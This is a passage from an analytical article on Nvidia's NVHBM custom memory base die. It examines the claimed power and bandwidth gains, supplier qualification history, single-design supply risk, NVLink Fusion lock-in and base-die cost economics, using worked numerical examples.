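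Nvidia probably measured the claimed 15% power saving at equal bandwidth, in which case a customer who uses all of the claimed 30% extra bandwidth will not get it. If NVHBM uses 15% less energy per bit but moves 30% more bits, it draws 1.3 × 0.85 = 1.105 times the power of standard memory, or about 10% more. For total power to fall by 15% at the higher bandwidth, energy per bit would have to fall by about 35%, or 1.2 picojoules. The wide interface uses less than that in total, so the DRAM or the rest of the base die would also have to become more efficient.

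### The claim of 15,000 extra XPUs

Nvidia claims that the power savings could make room for up to 15,000 more XPUs in a 1-gigawatt data centre with 2,000-watt chips. The arithmetic behind it appears to be:

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,000 W = 500,000 XPUs

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 515,000 ≈ 1,942 W per XPU

Each chip would need to save about 58 watts. If that is 15% of its HBM power, the HBM must have been using about 390 watts, just under a fifth of the chip's total.

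A total of 390 watts is reasonable, at about 49 watts for each of eight stacks. At 3.5 picojoules per bit, that power would move about 14 terabytes per second, while eight of GUC's HBM4E stacks could deliver about 25 at their peak. The claim therefore fits a processor that uses a little over half of its memory bandwidth on average.

The calculation divides the full gigawatt among the XPUs and leaves nothing for cooling, power conversion, networking or the accompanying CPUs. If XPUs used 60% of the power, the site would hold 300,000 of them before the saving. The saving would make room for about 9,000 more if each XPU's share of the other loads fell in proportion to its own power use, or about 5,300 if that share stayed the same.

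The power saving also depends on the customer not using the extra bandwidth. If the 15% saving applies per bit, an XPU that moved 30% more data would use about 41 watts more for memory than before, and the data centre could power fewer chips.

### Which workloads would run faster

How much a workload gains from bandwidth depends on how much arithmetic it does with each byte it reads:

speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

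*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the crossover point the critical intensity. A workload below it is memory-bound and speeds up in proportion to bandwidth. Faster memory doesn't speed up a workload above it, which is compute-bound, because the arithmetic units can't process the data any sooner.

A hypothetical processor that performs 10,000 trillion operations per second and reads 16 terabytes per second has a critical intensity of 625 operations per byte. If each weight takes up one byte, the processor does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, for every user in the batch. Ignoring the KV cache, it stays memory-bound up to a batch of about 312 users. With 30% more bandwidth, a batch of 32 runs 30% faster. A batch of 280 gains only about 12% before arithmetic becomes the limit, and a batch of 1,000 gains nothing.

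*SPAD* (2025) finds that decode shifts towards the compute limit at large batch sizes. However, the attention step, which reads the KV cache, stays memory-bound at any batch size. Prefill is usually compute-bound, but *SPAD* finds that it becomes more sensitive to bandwidth when the input is very short or very long. Ma and Patterson note that operators often run the two phases on different servers. A company could therefore put NVHBM in the decode servers and buy slower memory for prefill.

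This makes Nvidia's figure of 30% more performance per XPU look like a best case. Nvidia attributes the gain to more bandwidth, more die area and lower power together. A workload that is always waiting for memory would run 30% faster from the bandwidth alone. Extra arithmetic units would not speed it up, although using the area for on-chip memory could reduce the number of reads. A workload that spends half its time waiting for memory and half on arithmetic would run 13% faster with 30% more bandwidth, and 27% faster if arithmetic speed also rose by 25%.

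That second gain requires more power as well as more area. In the 2,000-watt example, everything except the HBM uses about 1,610 watts. If that consumption grew by 25% along with the computing circuits, the chip would need about 400 more watts, compared with the 58 watts saved on memory. A designer could stay within the limit by running the larger chip at a lower clock speed, but would lose some of the extra arithmetic speed.

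## Nvidia's case for one base die from three suppliers

Nvidia publicly argues that a standard NVHBM design would reduce the effort customers spend qualifying each supplier's memory, giving them "a faster path for bringing custom AI chips to market". 張 relays a manufacturing reason reported in October, that a common process would make parts built to one design more consistent.

### Why custom memory needs a common design

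Standard HBM is interchangeable because every maker's base die works with the same controller on the processor. If the controller moves into the base die and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each design their own, a processor designer would have to check three schedulers, three approaches to refresh and error handling, and three versions of a new link. A company with a small chip team might give up and buy from one maker. Nvidia's argument is strongest for such a company, because a common design would let it use custom memory and still have three suppliers.

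The manufacturing argument is narrower. Engineers can describe a controller's logic once, but must lay it out again for each foundry's process because the transistors and wires differ in speed, leakage and resistance. Two chips with identical logic can therefore have different top speeds, or draw different amounts of power at the same speed. A customer that buys both has to set limits the weaker one can meet.

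Nvidia was moving towards more uniform memory before it announced NVHBM. In September 2025, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that Nvidia was reducing customisation of HBM4 to speed up production and learning.

### How a customer qualifies a stack

Memory makers test their own products before a customer sees them. Samsung runs wafer acceptance tests, which an industry insider compared to a mock exam that uses the real exam paper, according to an Aju News report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung 12H HBM3e Reportedly Clears NVIDIA Tests After 18-Month Setback* (2025). The maker then sends samples to the customer, and qualification proceeds roughly as follows:

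1. The customer tests the stack on its own, to see whether every layer works and whether the stack meets its limits for speed, power and errors.
2. The customer tests the stack with the processor. The controller has to read and write at full speed while the processor runs real work.
3. The customer tests the finished package, in which the stacks and the processor heat each other and expand at different rates. Nvidia's conditions for HBM4 included extremes of temperature, humidity and physical impact, according to a Hankyung report relayed in TweakTown's *SK hynix makes 'significant' progress in NVIDIA's extensive HBM4 tests*.
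4. The customer repeats all this for the next supplier.

The second and third steps overlap in practice, because a stack normally needs an interposer to connect to the processor. If a stack fails at any point, the maker may have to change its circuits or production process and submit new samples. Approval may also come in phases. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) described a possible second round of certification after the first suppliers had passed, to give the others more time.

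Nvidia tested both the eight-layer and twelve-layer versions of Samsung's HBM3E. If three suppliers each offered two stack heights, Nvidia would have to qualify six products for one processor. An NVLink Fusion customer such as Amazon would have to do similar work for its own chip.

A common base die would remove some of this work. Nvidia has not published a list of the tests it expects to drop, but the structure of the stack suggests this division:

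| Stage | Work that customers could do once | Work that remains for each maker |
|---|---|---|
| Base die before stacking | Checking the controller, link and PHY designs | Checking that the die works with that maker's core dies |
| Stack alone | Writing most of the test programme | Testing DRAM speed, data retention, bonds and heat |
| Stack with processor | Tuning the link and checking how the controller behaves | Confirming that the DRAM keeps up at full speed |
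| Finished package | Designing the connections to the interposer | Testing for warping, overheating and failed bonds |

The TSVs in the common base die also have to line up with those in each supplier's core dies. A maker of standard HBM designs both dies, so it can choose the layout. For NVHBM, either all three makers must adopt one layout or Nvidia must produce a variant of the base die for each of them, and each variant would require some of the testing that a single die avoids.

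Mistakes in the bottom row of the table may be the most expensive, and a common base die helps least there. SK Hynix bonds its stacks with a process called MR-MUF, which melts all the tiny solder bumps at once and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. 陳 (2026), in *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2*, expects SK Hynix to keep this step for NVHBM. Industry sources told Han (2026), in *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips*, that competition over the next high-capacity HBM would depend on how well each maker removes heat. A month later, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of eight-layer HBM4. It wanted more room to balance heat, packaging yield (the share of packages that work) and memory supply, according to DigiTimes' Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*.

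### Samsung's HBM3E at Nvidia

Samsung's twelve-layer HBM3E is the best-known case of a slow qualification. Samsung finished developing it in February 2024. The next month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed one on display at Nvidia's developer conference and said he had high expectations of Samsung's memory.

By November 2024 the tests had stalled. The Asia Business Daily's *Collaboration with Competitor TSMC* reported that they had gone on for more than a year with no clear end date, amid rumours of disagreements over yield and heat. (The South Korean outlet SR Times reported that Samsung's submissions began only in the second half of 2024, so the longer figure may include earlier versions.) Huang then said that Nvidia would approve the memory as quickly as it could.

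Approval took another ten months. In May 2025, Samsung's stack reportedly passed Nvidia's bare-die certification but still had to pass verification in a full package. In June it failed for the third time, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA's 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025), and Samsung aimed for a retest in September.

That attempt reportedly succeeded, about 19 months after Samsung had developed the product. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months* described Samsung as Nvidia's third supplier, with small initial volumes, while SK Hynix provided 75% of Nvidia's HBM3E. Aju News, however, reported that formal approval was still to come. SK Hynix had begun mass production of its own twelve-layer HBM3E a year earlier, and Micron had followed in early 2025.

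The delay shows how much a failed qualification can hurt both supplier and customer. Samsung lost more than a year of sales to the largest customer, and Nvidia had to rely heavily on SK Hynix. But a common base die would probably not have prevented the delay. The Korean Economic Daily, as relayed by TrendForce, credited the breakthrough to solving the heat problem, and Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division, had told engineers to rework the DRAM. A cooler base die might have given the DRAM a little more margin, but the reported fix was to the core dies, which each maker will still design and make for NVHBM.

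### The push for faster HBM4

Base dies mattered more in the next generation. Nvidia first announced its Rubin processor with 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, then raised the target because AMD's competing MI450 was due in 2026. The required data rate rose well above JEDEC's standard of 8 gigabits per second.

| Stage | Gigabits per second per line | Terabytes per second from eight stacks |
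|---|---|---|
| First Rubin specification, 2025 | 6.4 | 13 |
| Revised specification, September 2025 | 10 | 20.5 |
| Target in early 2026 | 10.8 | 22 |
| Expected in first shipments | about 9.8 | about 20 |

The first two rows come from SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. The last two come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), except for the 9.8, which is calculated from their estimate of about 20 terabytes per second. TrendForce put the revised requirement slightly higher, at above 11 gigabits per second.

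The three makers were in very different positions to meet it, because each had its own base die, made on a different process. TrendForce called the base die "decisive" for HBM performance and expected Samsung to have a larger share of output capable of 10 gigabits per second than either rival. SK Hynix and Micron would have to adjust their chips and their assembly to catch up.

All three suppliers changed their designs and submitted new samples, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026). TrendForce then expected mass production to start no earlier than the end of March 2026. It attributed the delay partly to the new speed and partly to strong demand for Nvidia's previous processors, which led Nvidia to revise Rubin's schedule.

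SK Hynix also had defects in some circuits, which tests found after it began certifying its customer samples in October 2025. It changed the circuits, adjusted its process and delivered improved chips in January 2026. TweakTown reports that these chips ran at 10 gigabits per second in ordinary conditions and at 9 to 10 in Nvidia's harsher tests.

Tom's Hardware reported in *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher* that Micron was already sampling parts in the 11-gigabit class, but in February 2026 Chu and colleagues considered it effectively out of the running for Rubin. On 5 June, Huang announced that all three makers had qualified and were in production for the platform, according to 钟 (2026) in *英伟达黄仁勋：三星、SK 海力士、美光通过认证，有资格供应 HBM4 内存*. His reported remarks did not include the speed at which each maker qualified, so it is unclear whether all three reached 10.8 gigabits.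 DigiTimes' Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* that SK Hynix began mass-production shipments to Nvidia at the end of June.

This history supports Nvidia's claim that different base dies lead to uneven supply, with two qualifications. First, Samsung also used newer DRAM than its rivals, 1c rather than 1b, so the base die can't account for the whole difference in speed. Nvidia's reported request would address both causes, since it covers 1c core dies as well as the base die. Second, the three HBM4 base dies had different designs, so their speeds are weak evidence for the October story's claim about how much one design would vary between processes. The die that TrendForce rated highest was made by Samsung's foundry, not TSMC.

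A more recent case suggests that qualification need not be slow when suppliers use separate base dies. Samsung's twelve-layer HBM4E, with its own 4-nanometre base die, reportedly passed Nvidia's tests in late September 2026, after Samsung began shipping samples in May. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026), which cites Hankyung, gives the memory's speed as 14 gigabits per second. Samsung has not confirmed the result. If the report is correct, Nvidia approved a Samsung-made base die in four to five months, weeks before the newspaper reported that Nvidia wanted TSMC to make the next one. However, HBM4E keeps the controller on the processor, so its base die was simpler to test than NVHBM's would be.

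### What interchangeable stacks are worth

Nvidia has good reasons to want all three makers. TrendForce judged in *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) that no single supplier could meet Rubin's needs. Prices for ordinary DRAM had also risen sharply since late 2025, making HBM relatively less profitable and leading the makers to reconsider how much capacity to give it. A customer with three approved suppliers can respond by moving orders, and it can also bargain. In 2024, industry observers told The Asia Business Daily that Nvidia wanted Samsung as a supplier partly for an advantage in price negotiations.

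Standard HBM already gives Nvidia much of this flexibility, but only at a speed every maker can reach. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD's MI450, report claims* says that relying on faster memory would leave Nvidia more exposed to variation between suppliers.

A made-up example shows the trade-off. Nvidia wants to build processors with eight HBM4 stacks each, all from the same maker. Maker A can supply 400,000 stacks that run at 10 gigabits per second, maker B 240,000 at 11, and maker C 160,000 at 9. Each gigabit per second of line speed gives a processor about 2.05 terabytes per second:

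8 stacks × 2,048 lines × 1 gigabit per second ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second

| Nvidia's choice | Processors | Terabytes per second each |
|---|---|---|
| One product at the slowest maker's speed | 100,000 | 18.4 |
| One product at 10 gigabits per second, without maker C | 80,000 | 20.5 |
| A separate product for each maker's speed | 50,000 (A), 30,000 (B), 20,000 (C) | 20.5 (A), 22.5 (B), 18.4 (C) |
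| A common base die with which all three reach 11 | 100,000 | 22.5 |

Selling processors at several speeds would use every stack at its full rate, and TrendForce thought Nvidia might do this with Rubin if the upgrade proved too difficult. But each product would then depend on one maker. If maker B lost half its output, Nvidia would lose 15,000 of its fastest processors, because stacks from A or C could not run at the same speed. With the common base die, any maker with spare capacity could make up the shortfall.

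The last row assumes that only the base die limited the speeds of A and C. If C's DRAM could run at only 10 gigabits per second, the common product would have to run at 10. That would still be 11% faster than the first option, but half of the gain would be lost.

With a common base die, Nvidia would also no longer benefit from memory makers competing to build a better one. In 2024 Samsung moved its HBM4 base die to a 4-nanometre process ahead of its rivals, which put it in a good position in 2025 to meet Nvidia's higher target. The makers would still compete on DRAM, stacking and cooling, but improvements to the base die would depend on Nvidia and its foundry.

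### A defect that reaches every supplier

When tests found faulty circuits in SK Hynix's HBM4 in late 2025, Samsung and Micron could carry on with their own designs, but a similar fault in a common base die would stop all three suppliers.

Suppose that any new base-die design has an independent one-in-ten chance of a defect that delays it by several months. With three separate designs, the chance that at least one supplier is late is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the chance that all three are late is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. With a common design, both chances are 10%. The average number of delayed suppliers is 0.3 either way. The common design makes delays less frequent, but it makes Nvidia a hundred times more likely to be left without any supply.

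Real risks are less independent than that. In 2025, Nvidia's higher speed requirement made all three makers revise their HBM4 at once, although each had its own base die. Customers of standard HBM also already depend on a single controller in their processor, and a serious bug there would affect every supplier's memory. NVHBM moves that shared risk into the stack and extends it to the rest of the base die. Nvidia could reduce the risk by putting the effort of checking three designs into checking one.

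A fault in the base die could be expensive to repair, though. Tests of the bare wafer would catch some defects before any DRAM is attached. But if a fault showed up only at full speed in a finished package, the makers would already have bonded twelve or sixteen good core dies on top, which they could not easily recover. The foundry would then have to make corrected wafers before any of the three makers could resume.

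A customer also could not switch to standard memory while it waited if its processor had only the PHY for Nvidia's narrow link, because standard HBM4E would not connect to it. To keep that option, the customer would have to design a second version of the chip or include the wide interface as well, which would use up the area NVHBM is meant to free.

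## The case that NVHBM moves control and revenue to Nvidia

A company that builds its processor around NVHBM depends on Nvidia for access to memory, even if it designed every other circuit itself. Some analysts think this dependence matters more than the gains in bandwidth and area. Counterpoint Research argues that Nvidia wants to extend its influence to XPUs, which other companies develop as alternatives to its GPUs. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution; Nvidia seeks to platformize cHBM* (Weng, 2026) describes NVHBM as a "managed" form of existing custom HBM and says Nvidia is using it to try to define how future custom chips connect to memory.

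No single company owns the JEDEC interface between memory and processor, so a processor designer can use it without asking a competitor. For NVHBM, Nvidia designs the controller, the link and the protocol (the rules for messages on the link), so it can decide when to change them, who may use them and what to charge.

Counterpoint accepts that moving the controller is a real architectural step. It argues that large cloud companies insist on owning only the compute die, the part that does the arithmetic, and that Nvidia can now sell them most of what surrounds it. Nvidia would then earn money from accelerators that compete with its own.

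In August, Counterpoint expected the memory makers to manufacture the base die to Nvidia's design. If the October report is right, TSMC will manufacture it instead and receive the manufacturing revenue that Counterpoint expected the memory makers to keep.

### What NVLink Fusion supplies

Large AI models run on many accelerators that constantly exchange intermediate results. NVLink is Nvidia's proprietary connection for this. The sixth generation links 72 accelerators in a rack and gives each one 3.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the others, according to Nvidia. Engineers call this kind of network "scale-up" because it makes many accelerators behave like one larger machine. A slower "scale-out" network connects the racks.

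NVLink originally worked only with Nvidia's own products. In May 2025 Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use NVLink. NVIDIA (2025) named MediaTek and Marvell among the first partners for custom AI chips, and Fujitsu and Qualcomm for CPUs.

The customer brings its own XPU. Nvidia provides a chiplet, a small separate chip in the same package, that connects the XPU to NVLink. It also offers switches to route traffic between XPUs, a link between XPUs and CPUs, a rack design called MGX, and management software. NVHBM adds the memory connection, so a complete system could divide up like this:

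| Part | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Compute die | The customer, often with a chip-design company |
| Core dies and stack assembly | Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron |
| Base-die design, including the controller | Nvidia |
| Base-die manufacturing | TSMC, according to the October report |
| Chiplet and switches for NVLink | Nvidia |
| CPU | Nvidia, a partner or the customer |
| Rack, power and cooling | Various manufacturers, to the MGX design |

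Nvidia's position is strongest in the memory interface and the scale-up network. It has less control over the rack, because many manufacturers can build the parts.

IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* argues that Nvidia wants to draw custom XPUs into its network before their designers adopt open alternatives. Liang's *NVLink licensing reshapes semiconductor alliance; potential Broadcom truce* points out a risk in this strategy, which is that making custom chips easier to deploy could reduce demand for Nvidia's own GPUs. But if a customer was going to build an XPU anyway, Nvidia is better off selling it the surrounding parts than nothing.

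### What Amazon has agreed to

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in December 2025 that it would use NVLink Fusion with its Trainium4 accelerator. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* describes the partnership as covering several generations. It also notes that AWS already designs its own CPUs, networking cards and accelerators, so it could have built more of the system itself than most customers could.

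Amazon will be able to put Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in a common rack architecture, so it could change the mix as demand shifts without designing a separate rack for each. It also keeps control of parts of the system. Amazon says its servers with NVLink Fusion will still use its own Nitro hardware for security and its own Elastic Fabric Adapter for networking.

Amazon's language about NVHBM is more tentative. Annapurna Labs "will now work with" the technology, which "would give" Trainium access to faster and more efficient memory. Nafea Bshara, a vice president of Annapurna Labs, said in NVIDIA's announcement that the company looked forward to collaborating in ways that would benefit "future AWS infrastructure designs". Neither statement includes a date, quantity or memory supplier. Amazon could use NVLink in Trainium4 as promised and still buy standard HBM for it.

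In the same announcement, Amazon describes a much larger plan to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. Amazon presents Trainium and the GPUs as complementary choices for its customers. The purchase gives Amazon some bargaining power over the terms of NVHBM, since Nvidia would not want to upset such a large buyer over a memory licence.

### MediaTek, Marvell and Broadcom

Many companies that want an XPU hire a design firm to turn their plans into a working chip. Nvidia can reach those companies by persuading the design firms to offer its technology.

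On 31 August 2026, MediaTek, already a launch partner for NVLink Fusion, agreed to offer it as a foundation for customers' accelerators, with NVHBM among its components (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers can tailor the memory and packaging to their workloads while Nvidia and MediaTek handle much of the engineering around the compute die. Counterpoint sees MediaTek as a sales channel to customers that Nvidia does not cover directly.

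Nvidia also bought $3.5 billion of MediaTek's convertible bonds, which are debt that the buyer can later turn into shares (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership*, 2026). The purchase made up about 90% of a $3.9 billion offering in which Google's parent, Alphabet, also took part, according to Focus Taiwan. Reuters' *Nvidia invests $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds* (2026) notes that the deal could add to investors' worries about circular financing, in which a supplier funds businesses that then support demand for its products.

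Marvell offered this kind of memory first. In December 2024, it announced a custom HBM architecture for all its custom-chip customers and said it was working with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix (Marvell, 2024). TrendForce reported that Marvell claimed up to 70% less interface power and up to 25% less silicon area, enough to fit up to 33% more HBM stacks. Counterpoint considers the architecture the same as Nvidia's and says Marvell specified it in more detail. Counterpoint sees Nvidia's advantages as a named customer and a rack standard that includes the memory.

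Marvell has been an NVLink Fusion partner since the programme launched in 2025. On 31 March 2026 it announced a broader partnership with Nvidia built on the programme, and Nvidia invested $2 billion in it. Marvell (2026) said it would provide custom XPUs and compatible scale-up networking. The two companies now work together on networking but could compete in memory. Liang reads the agreement as requiring Marvell to support Nvidia's interface but not necessarily its switches, which suggests that partners may not always have to adopt the full platform.

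Broadcom is the largest test of how far Nvidia's platform can spread. Liang writes that Broadcom designs Google's TPU accelerators, makes TPU racks for Anthropic, manufactures Meta's XPU and is developing one for OpenAI. It also dominates the market for Ethernet switch chips, so it competes with NVLink as well as with Nvidia's GPUs.

Counterpoint thinks NVHBM both hurts and helps Broadcom. Nvidia is now competing in Broadcom's business with a memory technology for which Broadcom has no equivalent base die. But Broadcom also benefits as the only large design company left for customers that want to avoid Nvidia, because MediaTek and Marvell now both work with NVLink Fusion. Liang speculates, without a statement from Broadcom, that it might also join if its customers ask for NVLink. For now, Broadcom's customers account for several of the biggest XPU programmes, so a platform without them would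 be far from controlling access to the whole market.

### The origin of the "three to four times" figure

The claim about revenue often starts from a report that a base die costs three to four times as much as a core die. 헤럴드경제's *SK하이닉스, 차세대 HBM ‘베이스 다이’ 인텔에도 맡긴다* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business about SK Hynix's reported interest in using Intel as a second foundry, attributes the ratio to unnamed industry sources. They were comparing the base die that TSMC makes for SK Hynix's HBM4 on a 12-nanometre-class process with the core dies that SK Hynix makes on its own 1b process.

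Other outlets repeated the figure without that context the same day. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026) relayed it in English as the newspaper's own estimate. In a headline shared in NewMaxx's *With The HBM Base Die Costing 3-4x As Much As The Core* (2026), Wccftech applied it to NVHBM and concluded that Nvidia would capture most of the value of HBM. However, the original comparison involved neither NVHBM nor a 3-nanometre base die.

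SK Hynix denied that it was considering Intel for HBM4E base dies. Its reported reply did not address the cost ratio.

The ratio is hard to interpret for two further reasons. The price SK Hynix pays for a base die includes TSMC's profit, while the core-die figure is probably SK Hynix's own production cost. If so, part of the gap is TSMC's profit. The value of a core die also depends on the DRAM market. If SK Hynix could use the same capacity to make ordinary DRAM worth twice the core die's production cost, a base die priced at four times that cost would be worth only twice as much as the core die.

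Herald Business expects the burden to grow with HBM4E. It adds that SK Hynix cannot easily pass on higher foundry costs because it sells much of its HBM under long-term contracts.

### A worked example for one stack

The ratio compares one base die with one core die, but a stack has twelve or sixteen core dies. The base die's share of the cost is therefore much smaller than the ratio suggests:

base-die share = base die ÷ (core dies + base die + assembly, testing and losses)

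The example below uses these inputs:

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One core die | $10 | Assumed |
| Assembly, testing and losses, 12 core dies | $40 | Assumed |
| Assembly, testing and losses, 16 core dies | $50 | Assumed |
| HBM4 base die, 12-nanometre class | $30 to $40 | Reported ratio applied to the assumed core-die cost |
| NVHBM base die, 3-nanometre | $80 | Assumed to cost twice the upper HBM4 figure |

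With four times the cost of a core die and twelve core dies, the calculation is:

$40 ÷ ($120 + $40 + $40) = 20%

The other cases follow in the same way:

| Base-die cost | Share with 12 core dies | Share with 16 core dies |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 16% | 12.5% |
| $40 | 20% | 16% |
| $80 | 33% | 28% |

The 20% result matches a 2025 estimate partly because the assumed assembly cost was chosen to fit it. That estimate came from the South Korean outlet Business Post, whose industry sources said TSMC's base dies could account for as much as 20% of SK Hynix's total HBM4 production cost, according to TrendForce. Without any assembly cost, the reported ratio puts the base die's share at 20% to 25% for twelve core dies and 16% to 20% for sixteen.

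An older Notebookcheck report points to a higher share. It said that using TSMC for the base die would raise SK Hynix's production cost by 50%. If nothing else changed, the base die would make up at least a third of the new total (50 ÷ 150). Either other costs rose too or the industry sources disagree, so 20% is only a rough guide to HBM4. The 33% for NVHBM is even less certain because it depends entirely on the assumed price of a 3-nanometre die.

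Under any of these figures, TSMC receives the money for manufacturing the base die. Sean (2026), in *HBM Base Die, Explained*, calls the foundry wafer "a second invoice", separate from the memory maker's sale of the finished stack. Nvidia would earn revenue from designing the die only if it had another source of income, such as a licence fee or a profit on reselling the dies.

Notebookcheck reported a price of about $500 for an HBM4 stack in 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a twelve-die NVHBM stack sells for the same price. The 5% fee and 50% markup below are also assumptions:

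| Arrangement | TSMC receives | Nvidia receives | Memory maker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia makes no separate charge | $80 | $0 | $420 |
| Memory maker pays Nvidia 5% of the stack's price | $80 | $25 | $395 |
| Nvidia buys the base die and resells it at a 50% markup | $80 | $40 | $380 |

These figures are revenues, before each company's own costs. The memory maker would still have to spend $160 on core dies and assembly. With a $40 HBM4 base die from TSMC and the same selling price, it would keep $460, so its largest loss in the example comes from the more expensive base die, not Nvidia's fee.

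Nvidia receives at most 8% of the price in these cases. To receive half the price, it would have to take $250 per stack, leaving the memory maker $170 to cover $160 of costs. The memory maker would have little reason to accept that when it could sell other kinds of DRAM. The claim that Nvidia will capture most of the value of HBM therefore depends on assumptions much more extreme than the reported cost ratio.

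Nvidia could instead charge the XPU customer directly, on top of the $500, so the fee wouldn't reduce what the memory maker receives. When Nvidia buys NVHBM for its own GPUs, no outside customer pays a licence fee, so Nvidia would benefit through better chips or lower costs.

Under the assumed charges, Nvidia would receive $200 to $320 for an XPU with eight stacks, or $200 million to $320 million for a million such XPUs. That is a modest sum for a company that put $3.5 billion into MediaTek alone. Counterpoint's case for higher revenue is more convincing when it includes the networking, system design and software that Nvidia could sell along with the memory.

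### The alternatives to Nvidia's design

Customers do not have to use NVHBM. An unnamed person in the memory industry told 郑 that the memory makers still offer standard HBM and will continue to make the core dies in custom products. A customer that keeps its own controller can buy standard HBM from any qualified supplier, though it gives up the savings in area and power that NVHBM is meant to provide.

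It could also use another company's custom design. Marvell's customers have nominally had that option since 2024. TrendForce, citing the South Korean outlet NewsPim, reports that SK Hynix has a team in California that works with American customers on base dies. Wang, the TrendForce analyst, told 郑 that she expects memory makers and chip designers to develop custom base dies together. If that becomes the usual arrangement, Nvidia's design will be one of several, and the memory makers will still help develop the others.

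Amazon's decision is evidence that the exchange can appeal even to a company with an experienced chip team. Its Annapurna Labs unit built earlier accelerators without NVHBM and could presumably do so again. The decision is weaker evidence about smaller customers, because a start-up that comes to NVLink Fusion through MediaTek may not have engineers who can design a controller, or enough orders to negotiate with Nvidia.

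A willing customer can also become dependent later. Before it starts designing a chip, it can compare several memory designs and bargain over the price. Once it has committed to Nvidia's link, the alternatives become slower and more expensive to adopt, and Nvidia would have more power to raise its charges. Long-term terms agreed at the outset would protect the customer from such increases.

### Lock-in through technology and through contracts

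An XPU built only for Nvidia's link cannot use standard HBM, so its maker would depend on Nvidia to some degree even if Nvidia gave the design away.

To switch back from NVHBM, the customer would have to restore the wide PHY and the controller on its chip. If it had filled the freed area with computing circuits, it would have to remove some of them or make the chip larger. It would also need a new interposer layout and another round of qualification.

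Switching to Marvell's custom HBM would still require the redesign unless its link were compatible with Nvidia's. Nvidia could make switching easier by publishing its protocol or adopting an open one, so that other companies could build base dies for the same XPU. Counterpoint describes Nvidia's link as private, so for now Nvidia is the only designer of a compatible base die.

This technical lock-in lasts as long as the chip design. The customer can choose again for its next generation if it still has the people and circuit designs needed to build a controller. That may be harder for a company that has relied on Nvidia for several generations than for one that has just started doing so.

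Contract terms could strengthen or weaken the dependence. Nvidia's technical post says customers get access to NVHBM base dies "through NVLink Fusion". TechRadar describes NVHBM as memory that almost nobody is allowed to buy. HotHardware says partners can license it but gives no terms, and Nvidia has not published any.

The most important unknown is whether customers can buy NVHBM without also using Nvidia's network, NVLink. Nothing technical requires customers to use both, because the memory link connects an XPU to its memory stacks, while NVLink connects XPUs to each other. If Nvidia sells them only together, customers who want the memory will also have to give up open networking. Otherwise, the lock-in is limited to memory.

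Licence terms other than the fee would affect how well a customer could handle a dispute or a shortage. A licence might guarantee supply of an older base die after Nvidia moves to a new one, or allow a second foundry to make it. It might also let memory makers sell finished stacks to an XPU designer without Nvidia's approval for each order. Without such rights, a customer could be vulnerable to disputes and shortages even if the fee were low.

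No regulator or competitor appears to have publicly raised NVHBM as an antitrust issue. Reuters' concern about the MediaTek deal was circular financing, which matters more to investors than to competition law. An antitrust complaint would probably focus on tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. It would therefore depend on the terms, which Nvidia has yet to disclose.

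## What Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron gain and give up

Nvidia's reported request would disrupt Samsung's plans more than SK Hynix's or Micron's, because the three makers already had different ways of producing base dies. In the table, "confirmed" means the company itself has said so.

| Maker | HBM4 | Standard HBM4E | NVHBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Own foundry, 4nm (confirmed) | Own foundry, 4nm (reported) | TSMC, 3nm (reported) |
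| SK Hynix | TSMC (confirmed), 12nm (reported) | TSMC, 12nm or 3nm (reported) | TSMC (reported), 3nm (reported by some outlets) |
| Micron | In-house, DRAM process (reported) | TSMC (confirmed), process undisclosed | TSMC (reported), 3nm (reported by some outlets) |

The 3-nanometre entries for NVHBM could change, because press reports about processes can turn out to be wrong. In December 2024 the Korea Economic Daily reported that SK Hynix would use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for HBM4, according to TechNode. The Chosun Daily later gave the process as 12-nanometre, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026).

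### Samsung's in-house strategy and its exception

Samsung is the only one of the three with its own foundry, so it can make the DRAM, the base die and the finished stack itself. Digital Today describes this as a turnkey strategy for winning back the business Samsung lost to SK Hynix during the HBM3E generation.

Samsung has a potential cost advantage in making its own base dies because SK Hynix and Micron have to pay TSMC's prices, according to a Business Post report relayed by TrendForce. The saving is probably small. Digital Today cites an estimate from the research firm TechInsights that the base die makes up about 15% of the cost of HBM4. Even if half of an outside foundry's price were profit, Samsung would save only 7% or 8% of the stack's cost by making the die itself. Samsung has probably gained more from the performance of its 4-nanometre die, which helped it meet Nvidia's higher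 speed target for HBM4.

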